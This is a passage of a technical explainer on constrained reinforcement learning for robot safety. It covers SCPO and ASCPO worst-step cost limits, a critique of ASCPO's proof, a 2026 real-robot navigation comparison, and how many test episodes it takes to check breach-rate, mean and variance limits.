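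$$D_t=\max(c_t-M_t,\,0).$$

Suppose the cost is the number of centimetres by which the robot is too close to a person, and its values over five steps are 0, 10, 30, 20 and 40. The highest cost so far rises by 0, 10, 20, 0 and 10, and these increases add up to 40, the cost of the worst step. SCPO can limit the expected sum of these increases with a trust-region update like CPO's. The update also includes a safety margin, which grows with the length of the episode and the size of the trust region. If the agent could solve each update exactly, the expected cost of the worst step would stay within the limit throughout training.

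The meaning of the limit depends on how the cost is defined. If a step has a cost of 1 when the robot is too close and 0 otherwise, the expected cost of the worst step is the share of episodes with at least one breach, so a limit of 0.01 allows a breach in 1% of episodes. If the cost is how many centimetres too close the robot is, a robot that comes 50 cm too close in a tenth of its episodes and keeps its distance in the rest has an expected worst-step cost of 5 cm. SCPO prevents a long episode's total from masking short violations, but it still averages over episodes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that violations remain possible because their guarantee holds only in expectation.

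A 2023 study compared SCPO with eight other algorithms in an extended version of Safety Gym, setting the cost limit to 0 for every algorithm that had one. SCPO came close to zero cost on tasks with simple robots, a drone, and two-legged and four-legged walkers, without losing reward. The other algorithms did not reach near-zero cost.

On the humanoid task, SCPO had the lowest cost per step but a higher cost per episode than several other algorithms. Zhao and colleagues attribute the higher cost per episode to longer detours around hazards, which lengthened the episodes. For example, an episode with six breaches in 300 steps has a lower rate than one with three in 100, but twice the total. A designer who cares about every breach would prefer the shorter episode.

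SCPO is also difficult in practice because most of the values its cost network must learn are zero. Every cost increment after the worst step of an episode is zero. Zhao and colleagues discarded enough of these zeros that they no longer outnumbered the other values. In a test with the drone, this raised the reward and brought the cost close to zero.

### Mean and variance of the worst step

The successor, Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization (ASCPO), adds variance in order to limit the worst step with high probability. Let $D$ now be the cost of the worst step in an episode. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, require

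$$\mathbb{E}[D]+k\operatorname{Var}(D)\le w .$$

By Cantelli's inequality, the probability that $D$ exceeds its mean by $k\operatorname{Var}(D)$ or more is at most

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D)}{\operatorname{Var}(D)+k^2\operatorname{Var}(D)^2}=\frac{1}{1+k^2\operatorname{Var}(D)} .$$

If the variance is never below some positive number $\psi$, the worst step stays within the limit with probability at least $1-1/(1+k^2\psi)$, so the designer has to know how low the variance can get. For example, if $D$ is in metres and its standard deviation is never below 0.1 m, a 99% guarantee needs $k\approx 99.5$. At a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the margin $k\operatorname{Var}(D)$ is about 1 m, which is what Cantelli's inequality requires. At 0.2 m, the margin is about 4 m, twice what is necessary, because doubling the standard deviation quadruples the variance. A limit on the mean plus a multiple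 of the standard deviation would avoid this problem and would not need $\psi$.

To predict how an update will change the variance, ASCPO splits the variance into two parts: the average variance from each starting state, and the variance of the expected worst step across starting states. Because the worst step is an undiscounted sum, the published proof bounds both parts for discounted costs and then lets the discount factor $\gamma$ approach 1. But one term in the bound is proportional to $(\gamma-\gamma^h)/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $h$ is a number of steps, and this term grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For ten steps, the expression is about 856 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 8,955 at $\gamma=0.999$. The paper replaces the term with a multiple of $h(1-h)$, which is negative when $h>1$. The proof therefore does not establish the guarantee as stated, although a different proof might.

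The program that Zhao and colleagues ran also departs from the theory. It treats some terms of the bound as adjustable settings and replaces some maxima over states with averages, because the maxima were unstable. They report that ASCPO handled limits that apply at every step significantly better than existing methods on simulated robots. This result supports the practical algorithm and does not depend on the theorem.

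### A tail-cost limit on a real robot

A more recent experiment uses distance to define a cost, then limits a tail statistic of that cost. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled robot to cross a simulated 10 × 10 m arena with eight obstacles. Each step costs 1 if the robot is less than 0.5 m from an obstacle, and the episode ends with a collision at 0.4 m. Their algorithm, VIA, is designed to keep the tail cost of the worst tenth of episodes at or below 10.

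After training, they also checked how small sensor errors would affect each policy. At every state along the robot's path, a program calculated the range of actions the network could choose if each input were off by up to 0.01. It then simulated nine actions from that range and recorded whether the robot would stay more than 0.4 m from every obstacle until its next decision.

| Algorithm | Limit on | Collisions | Mean cost | States that passed the check |
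|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 15.0% | Not reported | 98.4% |
| SAC with a multiplier | Mean cost | 36.0% | 3.52 | 94.3% |
| RCPO | Mean cost | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | Tail cost | 12.0% | 1.79 | 95.6% |
| CVaR-CPO | Tail cost | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% |
| VIA | Tail cost | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% |

RCPO, the multiplier method of Tessler and colleagues, had the lowest mean cost but more collisions than VIA. The cost function may partly explain this difference. A collision ends the episode, so a robot that drives straight into an obstacle accumulates cost over only a few steps, while one that passes close to several obstacles without touching them can accumulate it over many. The collision is the worse breach of the distance limit, but the robot that collides can have the lower total cost.

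The results do not show that limiting tail cost made VIA safer. Two other algorithms with a tail-cost limit collided far more often than RCPO, and CVaR-CPO collided more often than TD3, which had no limit. Also, VIA's multiplier rises when the mean cost plus an estimate of the 90th-percentile cost exceeds the budget, not when the tail cost does. For the earlier policy that has a cost of 100 in a tenth of episodes and 0 in the rest, that estimate can settle just above 0. The sum would then be about 10, roughly at the budget, while the tail cost is 100.

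The policy then controlled a real robot in a laboratory with the same layout. Over 500 trials, it collided in 8% of runs, almost five times the simulated rate. Yet 99.2% of the states passed the check, about the same share as in simulation. That share is an average over steps, so a few dangerous moments can have little effect on it, just as they can have little effect on an average cost. Similarly, 98.4% of TD3's states passed, even though it collided in 15% of runs.

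### What it takes to check each limit

A single step can prove that a robot has broken a distance limit. If the limit is 1 metre and the robot comes within 90 cm, no later behaviour can undo the breach. Episodes without a breach can only put an upper bound on the breach rate. If each episode independently contains a breach with probability $p$, the chance of 100 clean episodes is $(1-p)^{100}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about 3%, so 100 clean episodes show with 95% confidence that the breach rate is at most about 3%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean episodes, and no finite number could show that the rate is zero.

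No single episode can confirm or refute a variance limit, because variance describes the whole distribution. The standard error of an estimate from $N$ episodes is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu_4-\sigma^4}{N}},$$

where $\mu_4$ is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean. For the policy with ten costly episodes in a hundred, $\mu_4=0.1\times 90^4+0.9\times 10^4=6{,}570{,}000$ and $\sigma^4=810{,}000$. With 100 episodes the standard error is 240, or about 27% of the true variance of 900. A test could easily contain four costly episodes or sixteen, which would give estimates of about 380 and 1,340. Reducing the error to 5% would take about 2,800 episodes.

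For this policy, the mean is no easier to estimate than the variance, because both estimates depend on how many costly episodes happen to occur. Over 100 episodes, the standard error of the mean is 3, which is 30% of the true mean of 10. If the costs were normally distributed, 100 episodes would give the variance to within about 14%.

A model of the system can replace some of this testing. In covariance steering, the designer calculates the mean and covariance directly, and the result is as reliable as the assumptions about the dynamics and noise. The check that He and colleagues used requires the trained network and a model of how the robot moves. It took about 2.5 seconds per state, or nearly four minutes per run, and was possible only because they kept the network small.

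A robot can respond to distance while it is moving, for example by braking when a person comes too close, but it cannot respond to variance this way because a single moment has no variance. How reliably it brakes depends on the sensor. Suppose the sensor's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and the robot must react to anyone within 1 m. If it brakes only at readings below 1 m, it will miss a person standing exactly 1 m away half the time. Braking at any reading below 1.47 m reduces the misses to about 1%.
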